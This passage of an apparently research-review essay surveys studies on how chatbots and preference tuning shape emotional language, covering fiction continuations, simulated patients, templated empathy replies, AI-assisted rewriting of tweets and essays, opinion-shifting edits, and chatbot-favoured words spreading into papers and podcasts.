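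The survey of story generation cites a study in which people found human endings more surprising than the models' and preferred them. AI judges can rate stories differently. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) examined a popular benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria, including emotional complexity. Leading models scored between 81 and 84, while every human collection, including stories from *The New Yorker*, scored between 44 and 78. On the paper's own measure of narrative tension, *New Yorker* stories scored highest, at 0.765, ten leading models averaged 0.63, and two amateur collections fell in between. A model tuned on such a judge's preferences could learn to write predictable stories that human readers like less.

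Difficulty planning ahead may also explain why chatbot stories are emotionally flat. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that a story has to keep each passage emotionally coherent while building an emotional arc across the whole, and that models struggle to do both. A sentence that seems flat on page one may be there to make a scene on page thirty painful. A model that can't plan that far ahead would write flatter stories regardless of how people had rated its answers.

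Li and colleagues have the best human baseline, because their models and the human authors continued the same stories. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the text and compared Olmo's continuations with the author's own. For stories from *The New Yorker*, these are the approximate percentages of sentences that their classifier assigned to each group:

| | Human authors | Base model | Finished model |
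|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20 | 47 | 7.5 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21 | 33 | 13 |
| Neutral | 29 | 13 | 45 |

The base model's writing was far more dramatic than the human authors', while the finished model's was much flatter. Unlike in the news study, pretraining moved the text away from neutrality, and later training moved it toward neutrality. The base model was given no instruction, which may account for some of the difference. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after instruction training, which mainly reduced tension.

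Other model families came closer to the human level than Olmo. The tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity in 39%, 35% and 33% of their sentences, compared with 41% for the human authors and between 55% and 68% for the base versions. Tuning lowered the rate in every family, but only Olmo's fell to half the human level. Qwen's tuned version matched *The New Yorker* more closely on this measure than its base version did.

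The finished Olmo also became less responsive to the story it was continuing. Human stories in *The New Yorker* had 17.8 percentage points more conflict, surprise and curiosity than those on StoryStar. When Olmo continued stories from these two collections and a third from writing workshops, the largest gap between collections was 3.3 points. This is homogenization as well as blunting, because the continuations of very different stories had about the same amount of drama.

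### Playing a patient

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, found the opposite of blunting. Medical students practise interviews with actors who play patients, and the researchers tested whether ten models could do the same job. They took 21 transcripts of such interviews about breathing problems, with 1,095 exchanges in all. Each model received a profile of the patient's symptoms and history and then answered the clinician's original questions one at a time. The same classifier as in the news and climate studies gave these percentages for the most common labels:

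| Label | Human actors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.3 | 51.0 |
| Disgust | 13.5 | 20.4 |
| Sadness | 8.5 | 13.8 |
| Fear | 2.6 | 9.5 |

The models also used a more varied vocabulary than the actors. Length may explain part of the emotional difference, because a longer answer has more room to express a worry. The actors averaged 12.9 words per answer, and most of the models used more, up to 89.7 for Mixtral. But GPT-4o averaged 11.8 words, and its share of neutral answers still differed from the actors' by 22 percentage points.

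The classifier may also have labeled descriptions of symptoms as emotions. One profile describes a cough that brings up green and yellow "gunk", and the classifier could label a model's detailed description of the phlegm as disgust even if the imaginary patient feels none. Real patients may be more frightened than the actors who stood in for them. So the study shows that models in this role express more negative emotion than actors do, but not whether they express more than real patients would.

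### How the prompt and the role set the tone

The patient study used some of the same model families as the climate study, so a general inability to express negative emotion can't explain the neutral replies about climate change. The chatbot's role is the more likely explanation. A chatbot playing a patient writes as the person with the problem, while one answering a post writes as a helper, and helpers seldom rage at the people they are helping. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the shift toward neutral was also stronger when the models replied to a post than when they continued it as its author.

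Playing a role doesn't guarantee strong emotion. The models that Fazzi and colleagues tested also played characters, but their replies were generally calmer and more pleasant than requested. This is compatible with the patient study because the two used different standards. Fazzi and colleagues compared models with the emotional state they had requested, which could be extreme, while the patient study compared models with people who answered a doctor's questions briefly and mostly neutrally. A model can therefore sound less panicked than requested but still more anxious than an actor describing a cough.

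The topic affects the emotion in chatbot text at least as much as the role does. Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Mental Health*, asked eight chatbots 20 questions each about depression, anxiety and stress. They repeated the questions for six kinds of user, such as a woman, an old person or a student, which produced 2,880 answers. Answers about anxiety had an average fear score of 0.974, close to the maximum of 1. Answers about depression scored 0.686 for sadness, and those about stress scored 0.755 for optimism. The description of the user made hardly any difference.

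However, an answer to "Do I need any tests to diagnose my condition?" has to mention anxiety if anxiety is the condition, and a classifier can label the answer anxious because of its subject rather than its tone. The study also has no human answers for comparison. Its main lesson is that a difference in topic can look like a difference in emotion. Researchers who compare chatbot answers about stress with human posts about depression will find the chatbots more optimistic, even if they would not be on the same topic.

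### A template for empathy

In their study of replies to people in distress, Gueorguieva and colleagues kept the topic constant by having people and chatbots answer the same Reddit posts. They divided the language of empathy into ten tactics:

| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | Expresses a reaction to the news | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation (V) | Reassures the person that the feeling is normal | "You're not overreacting" |
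| Empowerment (E) | Praises the person's character or abilities | "You are going to get through this" |
| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates the problem or the feeling | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Reappraisal (R) | Offers another way to see the situation | "that was out of your control" |
| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information (I) | Gives facts or resources | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
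| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | Offers personal help | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" |
| Questioning | Asks about the situation or the feeling | "How are you feeling?" |

The first of two samples had 290 replies by 27 hired writers with a background in psychology and 303 by three chatbots, and human coders marked the tactics in it phrase by phrase. The second had 1,000 popular Reddit comments and 2,962 replies by newer versions of the same chatbots, and a language model marked the tactics.

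Each reply then becomes a string of letters. A reply that paraphrases, validates and gives advice is PVA. To describe the order of the tactics, the researchers used a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. Their full template is

> `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets list the tactics allowed at that point, `+` means one or more of them in any order, and `?` means at most one. A matching reply may open by expressing sympathy. It then paraphrases or validates, and may add another reaction or a compliment. After that, it alternates practical blocks (advice, information and paraphrasing) with supportive blocks (validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal). A shorter reply also matches if it stops at the end of one of these blocks.

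The researchers give an example by GPT-4 Turbo, written to someone who flies into a rage and self-harms over a video game:

| Part of the template | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| `^X?` | Expresses sympathy: "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | Restates the "intense rage and frustration" and calls strong feelings about the game understandable |
| `[XE]?` | Expresses concern |
| `[AIP]+` | Restates that the game is leading to extreme reactions and self-harm |
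| `[VXER]+` | Calls recognizing the problem "an important first step" |
| `[AIP]+` | Suggests time limits, breathing exercises and physical activity, and explains how they help |
| `[VXER]+` | Reframes losing as "part of the learning process" |
| `[AIP]+` | Suggests talking to a trusted person or a therapist |

After the template, the reply adds a reminder that well-being matters more than any game, more advice, and "You're not alone in this", so the template covers 80.8% of the reply.

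The template fitted far more of the chatbots' replies than of the human ones:

| Writers | Replies that fit | Average share of a fitting reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |

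The researchers developed the template on the sample used in the first four rows, so the last four are a fairer test. But even those rows compare human text with a template designed around chatbot text. A template designed around Reddit comments would presumably fit more of the comments.

Self-disclosure explains some of the gap. The template doesn't include it, so a reply that begins with "I went through this last year" doesn't match. Most commenters shared an experience of their own somewhere in their reply. The chatbots in the first sample never did, and they would have had to invent one. But few of the hired writers did so either, and they still matched the template only about half as often as the chatbots. Length can't explain the gap between the hired writers and GPT-4 Turbo, because both averaged 234 words per reply.

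The chatbots' replies were similar to one another, but each was varied within itself. In the first sample, they used between 5.1 and 5.5 different tactics on average, compared with 5.5 for the hired writers.

The template also allows wide variation in wording. Almost every chatbot reply contained a paraphrase, which can repeat the emotional words of the original post. "Rage" and "frustration" in GPT-4 Turbo's reply are part of a paraphrase, so they may well be the user's own words. A chatbot could therefore use a wide emotional vocabulary across thousands of replies with the same structure. Without a count of emotional words, it is unknown whether the chatbots' vocabulary was as uniform as their tactics.

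### Good for each reader but uniform overall

In the same study, 500 people rated the replies from the first sample for empathy on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The hired writers averaged 3.71 and the three chatbots between 4.14 and 4.20. The researchers cite a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI, but they also note that people rate a reply as less empathic when they are told that an AI wrote it.

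The researchers conclude that chatbots have learned a well-liked template. But the ratings compare chatbots with people, so they don't show that readers liked the template itself. Readers may have liked the fluent prose or the amount of advice instead. A better test would compare ratings of human replies that fit the template with ratings of those that don't.

If readers really do like the template, it can help each of them and still make replies uniform. A rater judges one reply to one post, and so has no reason to mark it down because thousands of other people received the same structure. Preference tuning also scores replies one at a time, so it doesn't penalize the repetition either. Typicality bias would strengthen the effect, but uniformity could arise without it.

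A high average can also hide readers who would have preferred something else. Suppose every reader rates the template 4.2, while six readers out of ten rate a blunter reply 3 and the other four rate it 5, for an average of 3.8. A chatbot tuned on average scores will learn to use the template with all ten, although four of them would have preferred the blunt reply. A more varied chatbot that could tell the two groups apart and give each its favourite would please readers more, raising the average to about 4.5.

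The ratings are also a poor guide to how well the template would work over months of use. The researchers expect its predictable rhythm to become noticeable only after several conversations, but each rater saw just four to eight replies, including at least one by a person. In the first sample, at least 89% of each chatbot's replies gave advice, while at most 11% asked a question about the person's situation or feelings. The raters hadn't written the posts, so they couldn't know whether that advice fitted the parts of the story the writer had left out.

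## What happens to feeling when a chatbot helps a person write

A chatbot that helps a person write a message can weaken, strengthen or replace the feeling the person wanted to express. Researchers can measure the change by comparing the person's draft with the edited version. The draft is a better baseline than those used in most comparisons of chatbot text with human text. The results seem to conflict, because tweets became more neutral when chatbots rephrased them, but student essays gained emotional words when chatbots revised them.

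### Suggestions from a base model and a tuned model

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) bears most directly on tuning because it compares help from a base model with help from a tuned one. Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to answer questions such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci, and one with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The researchers randomized the order and the topics, and collected 100 essays per condition, ten on each of ten topics.

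The help worked like autocomplete. When a writer pressed the Tab key, the model offered five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Writers had to ask at least five times per essay. They asked about nine times, accepted about 70% of the time, and ended up with essays in which the model had written roughly a third of the characters. These figures were similar for the two models, so heavier use of one model can't explain the differences between them:

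| | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of main points between essays on a topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Different words ÷ total words | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| Different five-word sequences ÷ total | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Different main points ÷ total | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.877 |

Padmakumar and He had another model list each essay's main points, and then grouped points with similar wording. The scores in the last row depend on how similar two points must be to count as one, but the tuned model had the lowest score at all four thresholds they tried. Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than the others. Essays written with the base model did not differ significantly from those people wrote alone.

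The software recorded every keystroke, which let the researchers separate the writers' words from the model's. The writers' own text repeated phrases about as often with either model as it did when they wrote alone. The extra repetition came from the tuned model's text. Its suggestions were also more alike, scoring 0.20 on a measure of overlap against 0.11 for the base model, so a writer who asked for five ways to continue had less variety to choose from.

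Similarity rose by only about 8%, and the evidence for that rise is a little weaker than the significance test implies. The test assumes that the 100 scores are independent, but each essay's score is its average similarity to the other nine on its topic. OpenAI had also trained the tuned model to follow instructions and built it on a later base model than davinci, so human preferences alone may not explain the difference.

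Padmakumar and He did not measure emotion either, but their keystroke result suggests a limit on how much autocomplete could narrow emotional vocabulary. Suppose someone uses ten emotional words equally often, and a model then supplies a third of the emotional words in their writing, always choosing one of those ten, "overwhelmed". The share of "overwhelmed" rises to 40%, and the effective number of words falls from 10 to 7.3. The loss is noticeable, but much of the variety remains because the writer still chooses two-thirds of the emotional words. When a chatbot rewrites the whole message, none of the writer's own choices are sure to remain.

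Later studies found similar effects with other kinds of help. Abdulhai and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that AI made individuals' work more creative but the group's work less diverse, and Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), who found that AI suggestions moved writing toward Western styles. Padmakumar and He cite a study from before ChatGPT, in which Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) showed that people who used predictive keyboards wrote shorter image captions with fewer rare words. A tool that suggests likely words can evidently narrow people's vocabulary without preference tuning.

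### Rephrased tweets

Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal studied complete rewriting in *Echoes of authenticity* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2025). They had language models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change and compared each tweet's sentiment before and after. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, tweets with strong positive or negative sentiment became markedly milder. The researchers tried several models and prompts, including one that told the model to preserve the original sentiment, and found the same drift toward neutral each time. They also found it in Amazon product reviews.

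Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment*, an account of an earlier version of the study, reports that negative tweets moved further toward neutral than positive ones did, which made the rephrased tweets more positive overall. The tweets' sentiment also varied less after GPT-4 rephrased them.

The drop in variation helps rule out regression to the mean. If a sentiment score contains random error, the tweets with the most extreme scores will tend to score closer to average when measured again, even if the new wording is just as strong. But random error alone would also move other tweets away from the average, leaving the overall spread unchanged. Since the spread shrank, the rewriting must have removed something that the sentiment score measures.

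The chatbot may not have removed emotional words. The researchers used VADER, a sentiment lexicon with added rules for features such as negation, capital letters and exclamation marks. If a chatbot changes "This is INSANE!!!" to "This is insane.", VADER gives the second version a milder score, although the emotional word is the same. People use capitals and exclamation marks to express feeling online, so removing them would blunt the feeling without reducing the emotional vocabulary. The study also lacks human rephrasings for comparison.

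Research on simplifying posts points to the same cues. In *Emotion-aware text simplification of user generated content using LLMs*, Bezobrazova, Sokova and Orasan (2026) had several models make social media posts easier to read for adults with intellectual disabilities. Many posts kept the same emotion. The emotion was especially likely to change in posts that had expressed it weakly or ambiguously, and the causes included changes in tone and formatting. The models' outputs also differed greatly from one another.

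This can be reconciled with the finding that strongly worded tweets lose the most sentiment, because a post can lose intensity but keep its emotion, as when "I'm absolutely livid about this" becomes "This makes me angry". A faintly wistful post has less intensity to lose, but a small change of wording can leave a reader unsure whether it was sad at all.

Wang and colleagues worried mainly about researchers who use tweets to study public opinion. When they used rephrased tweets to repeat earlier research on attitudes to climate change, the results differed noticeably. One of the two remedies they proposed is a statistical model that estimates a tweet's original sentiment from the rephrased version. This could work well on average, but it is risky if nobody knows which tweets a chatbot has edited. For example, if rephrasing reduces every score to 60% of its original value, dividing by 0.6 recovers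 the originals, but it also raises an unedited tweet's score from 0.6 to 1.

The other remedy is to train the language model further so that its rephrasings keep a more human level of sentiment. ScienceBlog reports that this showed promise, which casts doubt on the article's suggestion that neutralizing sentiment is inherent to these models. If further training can reduce the effect, at least part of it comes from how developers trained them. Neither remedy restores the original words. A corrected score can show that a tweet was originally very negative, but not whether its author was frightened or disgusted.

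### A trial with 100 writers

People don't always ask a chatbot to rewrite a whole text, so Abdulhai and colleagues also observed how people choose to use one. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a chatbot and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use as much or as little as they liked.

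The researchers classed 28 of the 55 people in the second group as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and 12 of the 55 refused to generate any text with it. On a map of the essays' meaning, the light users' essays were scattered much like those of the control group. The heavy users' essays formed a small, tight cluster.

Heavy users were 68.9% more likely than the control group to take no side on the question. This appears in the paper's abstract as a nearly 70% increase in neutral essays, which is a relative increase, not the share of essays that were neutral. "Neutral" refers to an essay's position, not its tone. For example, "Money has brought me joy and misery in equal measure" takes no side but names two strong feelings.

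The chatbot may also not have caused all of the increase. Randomization makes the 45 people without access comparable with all 55 who had it, but the heavy users chose to use it heavily. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness might be more inclined both to let a chatbot write the essay and to take a neutral position. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a survey in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect.

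The heavy users' essays contained about half as many pronouns as the control group's and a third more adjectives, which the researchers interpret as a move away from first-person experience. This could affect emotional language, because people usually describe their own feelings in the first person. For example, "I was terrified of the rent" might become "Financial insecurity can be a source of significant stress", which still contains an emotional word but no longer says that anyone was afraid.

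Heavy users noticed some of this. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs. But they were about as satisfied as the control group, so dissatisfaction is unlikely to stop people from using chatbots this way.

### Revisions of the same essays

The revisions of student essays allow a fairer comparison, because people and chatbots worked from the same drafts. The 86 students wrote essays on self-driving cars in 2021, then revised them after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They then counted words with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which labels words by emotion and as positive or negative.

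| Change from the first draft | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words | typically under 5% | up 37–54% |
| Negative words | typically under 5% | up 24–38% |
| Words associated with trust | typically under 5% | up 17–53% |

These increases are well short of the rough doubling the researchers describe in their introduction, but still large compared with the students' own changes. The increases were even larger when the chatbots received no expert comments, so the comments didn't cause them.

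The chatbots also replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a measure of how much a revision's word distribution differs from the first draft's, where 0 means no difference, most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. Changes this large gave the chatbots plenty of opportunity to replace the students' words with ones they favour, though the scores don't show whether the new vocabulary was narrower.

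One of the edits shows how a text can lose feeling even as its share of emotional words rises. A student mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber", which GPT-5 mini changed to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". Plainly negative words went from one in 13 ("death") to two in eight ("fatal" and "collision"), or from 8% to 25%. But the new version leaves out the woman, who was most of the reason to feel anything.

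Part of the increase in the share of emotional words may come from the removal of other words. The chatbots cut pronouns by 40–60% and determiners, such as "the" and "this", by 25–50%. These words rarely have emotional associations, so cutting them raises the share of words that do. Suppose a 1,000-word essay contains 40 positive words and 180 pronouns and determiners. If a chatbot deletes half of those 180 and changes nothing else, the positive share rises from 4.0% to 4.4%, an increase of 10%. That is too small to explain the whole result. The chatbots also used 57–90% more adjectives, many of which probably do have emotional associations.

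Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be responsible. A model trained to please as many people as possible might learn to write whatever most readers find convincing, which could include more emotional language and more statistics. They liken this to clickbait. The idea is plausible, but the researchers tested three finished chatbots and did not compare them with their base models. The students' essays were also meant as opinion pieces for a local newspaper, and a human editor trying to make them more persuasive might have added emotional words too.

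### Edits that shift opinions

A chatbot can change what a person appears to believe as well as how strongly they seem to feel. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* by having nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the author's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each post's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

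When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts on six topics, it moved them toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models behaved similarly, though a few topics showed no significant shift. In the researchers' imagined opening example, a user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in education, and the improved post begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI".

This study measured opinions rather than feelings, but some of the shift could come from friendlier wording. The six topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and a consistent political bias would be unlikely to favour both. If a chatbot makes posts more upbeat in general, classifiers may well place them closer to typical supportive posts. That can't be the whole explanation, since posts about atheism shifted the other way. The shifts also changed predictably when the researchers added a political viewpoint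 to the model's instructions, so the classifiers do detect opinion to some extent.

To estimate the long-run effect, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard model of how opinions spread. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions they see in other people's posts:

> new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they see

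The number λ is the person's stubbornness. The chatbot edits every post before others read it. In the simplest version, an author with opinion x publishes a post that expresses

> m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the opinion toward which the chatbot pulls every post, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. If everyone is equally stubborn and, in total, equally influential, the average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of a single round of edits multiplied by

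> (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.40, ν is 0.70, m is 0.8 and λ is 0.3. One round of edits raises the average opinion in the posts by 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, to 0.46. The multiplier is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6, so the average opinion people hold ends up at about 0.50. The shift grows because readers partly adopt the edited opinions and then write posts that the chatbot edits again.

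In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the effect of one round of edits. That is an extreme case. In the simple version above, the multiplier is always below (1 − λ)/λ, so it could reach 8.9 only if people gave their own starting opinion about a tenth of the weight or less. The simulations assume, rather than test, that readers absorb opinions from edited posts. Applying the model to emotional vocabulary would require a similar assumption, that readers pick up the emotional wording of the posts they see.

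The study also shows that a platform's instructions to its chatbot can bias the chatbot's responses. X has a button that asks its chatbot, Grok, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the button's published instructions on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Grok backed up the posts opposing abortion rights more often than those supporting them. When the researchers removed a guideline calling for "challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer significant. In the conference abstract of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, they conclude that simple changes to the instructions can control such biases.

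This seems at odds with the tweet study, in which an instruction to preserve sentiment failed. But Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that a general instruction to preserve meaning failed. The changes that worked gave the model a specific viewpoint or removed a guideline that was pushing it in one direction. "Keep the author's voice" may be too vague, since a chatbot can replace "livid" with "frustrated" without clearly violating it. An instruction to leave every emotional word unchanged would be more specific, but none of these studies tried it.

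### Why tweets lose emotion and essays gain it

The studies of tweets and essays differ in almost every respect, so a simple comparison of their results can't show which difference matters:

| | Tweets | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | Short posts about climate change | Arguments about self-driving cars |
| Instruction | Rephrase the text | Revise the text |
| Instrument | VADER, a net score adjusted for strength | NRC lexicon, the share of positive and negative words |
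| Result | Closer to neutral | More positive and more negative words |

The instruments could produce opposite results for the same edit. VADER adds up the scores of positive and negative words, so they can cancel out, while the NRC lexicon counts them separately. Suppose a post has one emotional word with a score of −3, and a chatbot replaces it with two words that score −2 and +2. The number of emotional words doubles, but the total goes from −3 to 0. The NRC lexicon also ignores strength, so replacing one word for fury with two for mild irritation would count as an increase in negative language.

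Cancellation alone doesn't explain the results. The ranges that Abdulhai and colleagues found include increases of 45% in positive words and 30% in negative ones. With those increases, and if all words were equally strong, a text with 60 positive and 80 negative words would end up with 87 and 104, so its balance would move slightly toward neutral, from −20 to −17. But a text with 80 positive and 60 negative words would end up with 116 and 78, and its balance would almost double, from +20 to +38. Positive tweets also became more neutral, so the chatbots must have used weaker words in them, removed emphasis such as exclamation marks, or added negative words.

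Genre may contribute, but there is little evidence for this. The drift toward neutral also appeared in product reviews, which shows that it isn't limited to tweets. Essays might still differ, because improving an argument can mean adding words such as "promise" and "benefits". A test would have to give chatbots the same instruction in each genre and measure the results with the same instrument.

Another possible explanation is the text's starting intensity. A chatbot might pull every text toward the same moderate level of emotion, much as the chatbot in the opinion model pulls every post toward ν. Suppose that level is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each edit moves the text halfway there. An edit would lower a furious tweet from 0.8 to 0.55 and raise a dry essay from 0.1 to 0.2. The same process would then blunt some texts and amplify others, making them more alike.

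This would fit the smaller variation among rephrased tweets and the greater loss in strongly worded ones. It also predicts that the mildest tweets should become more emotional and the most emotional essays less so. Researchers could check this within each set of texts, but the published averages don't show whether it happens. A test would need to allow for random error in the scores, which can create the same pattern by itself.

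The instruction affects how much a chatbot changes a text. Abdulhai and colleagues describe one of their prompts as asking for minimal edits, but it read "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". Under that prompt, and without expert comments, Gemini moved the essays' meaning by 0.347 on one embedding measure and GPT-5 mini by 0.240. When the prompt asked only for a grammar revision, the figures were 0.039 and 0.051. The claim that chatbots overhaul a text even when asked for minimal edits is therefore too strong, though grammar revisions were not always harmless. In one of them, Claude deleted the "perhaps" from a student's conclusion that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars".

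The instructions given to the chatbot are a less convincing explanation for the direction of the change. The tweets became more neutral under every prompt Wang and colleagues tried, and the essays gained emotional words with or without expert comments. Asking a chatbot to revise might still have a different effect from asking it to rephrase, since a request to revise invites it to add material.

The difference in instruments has the most support of the four explanations, because it follows from how the two tools calculate their scores and the Arizona example shows one of the mechanisms. It makes the results compatible, since edits can contain more emotional words and still express weaker feelings. To confirm that this happened, researchers would still need to score both sets of texts with both tools and with a lexicon that rates the strength of each word. They could also calculate the effective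 number of emotional words in the same texts to see whether the chatbots' edits reduced the range of emotional vocabulary.

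## Changes in human writing and speech since 2022

There is strong evidence that words chatbots favour have become more common in scientific papers, news and even unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. There is almost no evidence on whether people now use a narrower range of emotional words, because researchers have mostly tracked words such as "delve" and "crucial". The few who looked at emotion measured the share of emotional words, the kinds of emotion in a text, or how cheerful it sounded. None of the studies in this section measured how many different emotional words people use or how evenly they use them.

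### How excess words reveal chatbot use

A lexical-shift study compares how often a word appears with how often it would have appeared if earlier trends had continued. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, took the idea from estimates of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 and listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it, and then forecast its share in 2024:

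> forecast for 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

The study left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected writing that year. If a word was becoming rarer, the study assumed that its frequency would stay at the 2022 level, which keeps the estimated excess low.

In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its forecast. If the share had been 10% in 2021 and 10.5% in 2022 (invented figures), the forecast for 2024 would be 10.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 11.5%. The actual share would then be 16.7%, about 1.5 times the forecast. The ratio is more revealing than the gap for rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as forecast.

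The gap also gives a minimum for chatbot use. If only chatbots pushed "potential" above its forecast, they must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts, or 78,000 of the roughly 1.5 million a year. The true number is higher, because a chatbot can edit an abstract without adding that word. To catch more of these cases, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", and found a gap of 13.4 points. For a separate group of 291 rarer words, the gap was 13.6 points. They therefore estimate that chatbots processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

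A forecast from two years of data is crude, but the change was far outside the normal range. Between 2013 and 2019, no word exceeded its forecast by more than one point. There were up to 190 excess words a year during the pandemic and 454 in 2024. The pandemic words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory", while those of 2024 were nearly all style words, two-thirds of them verbs. It is hard to think of an event other than the spread of chatbots that would make hundreds of style words more common at once.

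The estimates also varied between countries, from about 5% in the United Kingdom to about 20% in China and South Korea. This may partly reflect how carefully people edit. The method cannot detect a chatbot's draft if a native speaker has removed all the telltale words, such as "delve".

Kobak and colleagues sorted the excess words by content or style and by part of speech, but not by emotion. Some of the words, such as "crucial" and "pivotal", are evaluative but hardly express a feeling. A more basic limitation for studying narrowing is that the method looks for words that have become more common. If chatbots wrote "overwhelmed" in place of "gutted", "bereft" and "frantic", an excess-word study could detect the rise of "overwhelmed" but not the loss of the other three. To detect that loss, researchers would need to forecast the frequency of every word on an emotion list, look for shortfalls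 as well as excesses, and calculate the effective number of emotional words for each year.

### Written, edited or picked up

A word can become more common because chatbots write whole texts that contain it, because they add it when they edit people's drafts, or because people pick it up and use it unaided. An excess-word count combines all three. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge this, though they expect people's own adoption of the words to have a much smaller and slower effect. The difference matters for emotional vocabulary because a developer can change the words a chatbot writes or inserts, but a word that people have picked up may stay in the way they describe their own feelings.

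Unscripted speech is a good place to look for words that people have picked up from chatbots, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, transcribed podcasts and used an audio classifier to exclude scripted ones. Their collection now runs to April 2026 and has 824,634 episodes. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a weighted mix of words that it neither favours nor avoids, choosing the weights so that the mix matched the favoured word's frequency over time before ChatGPT's release. This method, called synthetic control, is more reliable than a trend drawn from two points in time.

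Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts was about 44% above its comparison level (margin of error 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, with no clear rise in sports podcasts or a general sample. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the evidence was clear for only 13.

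These increases are far smaller than the 28-fold excess of "delves" in biomedical abstracts. Podcasters and biomedical researchers are different groups, but the contrast fits Kobak and colleagues' expectation that most of the change in writing comes from chatbots writing or editing the text.

The change can also reverse. In the last six months of data, "delve" was 15% below its comparison in science podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then the word was notorious as a sign of chatbot text, and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their comparisons.

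Yakura and colleagues found that the words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech. Speakers therefore seem to have added some of the chatbot's words without dropping their own, which would slightly widen rather than narrow their vocabulary. However, a few years may be too short for people to lose a word, and the study didn't examine emotional words separately.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

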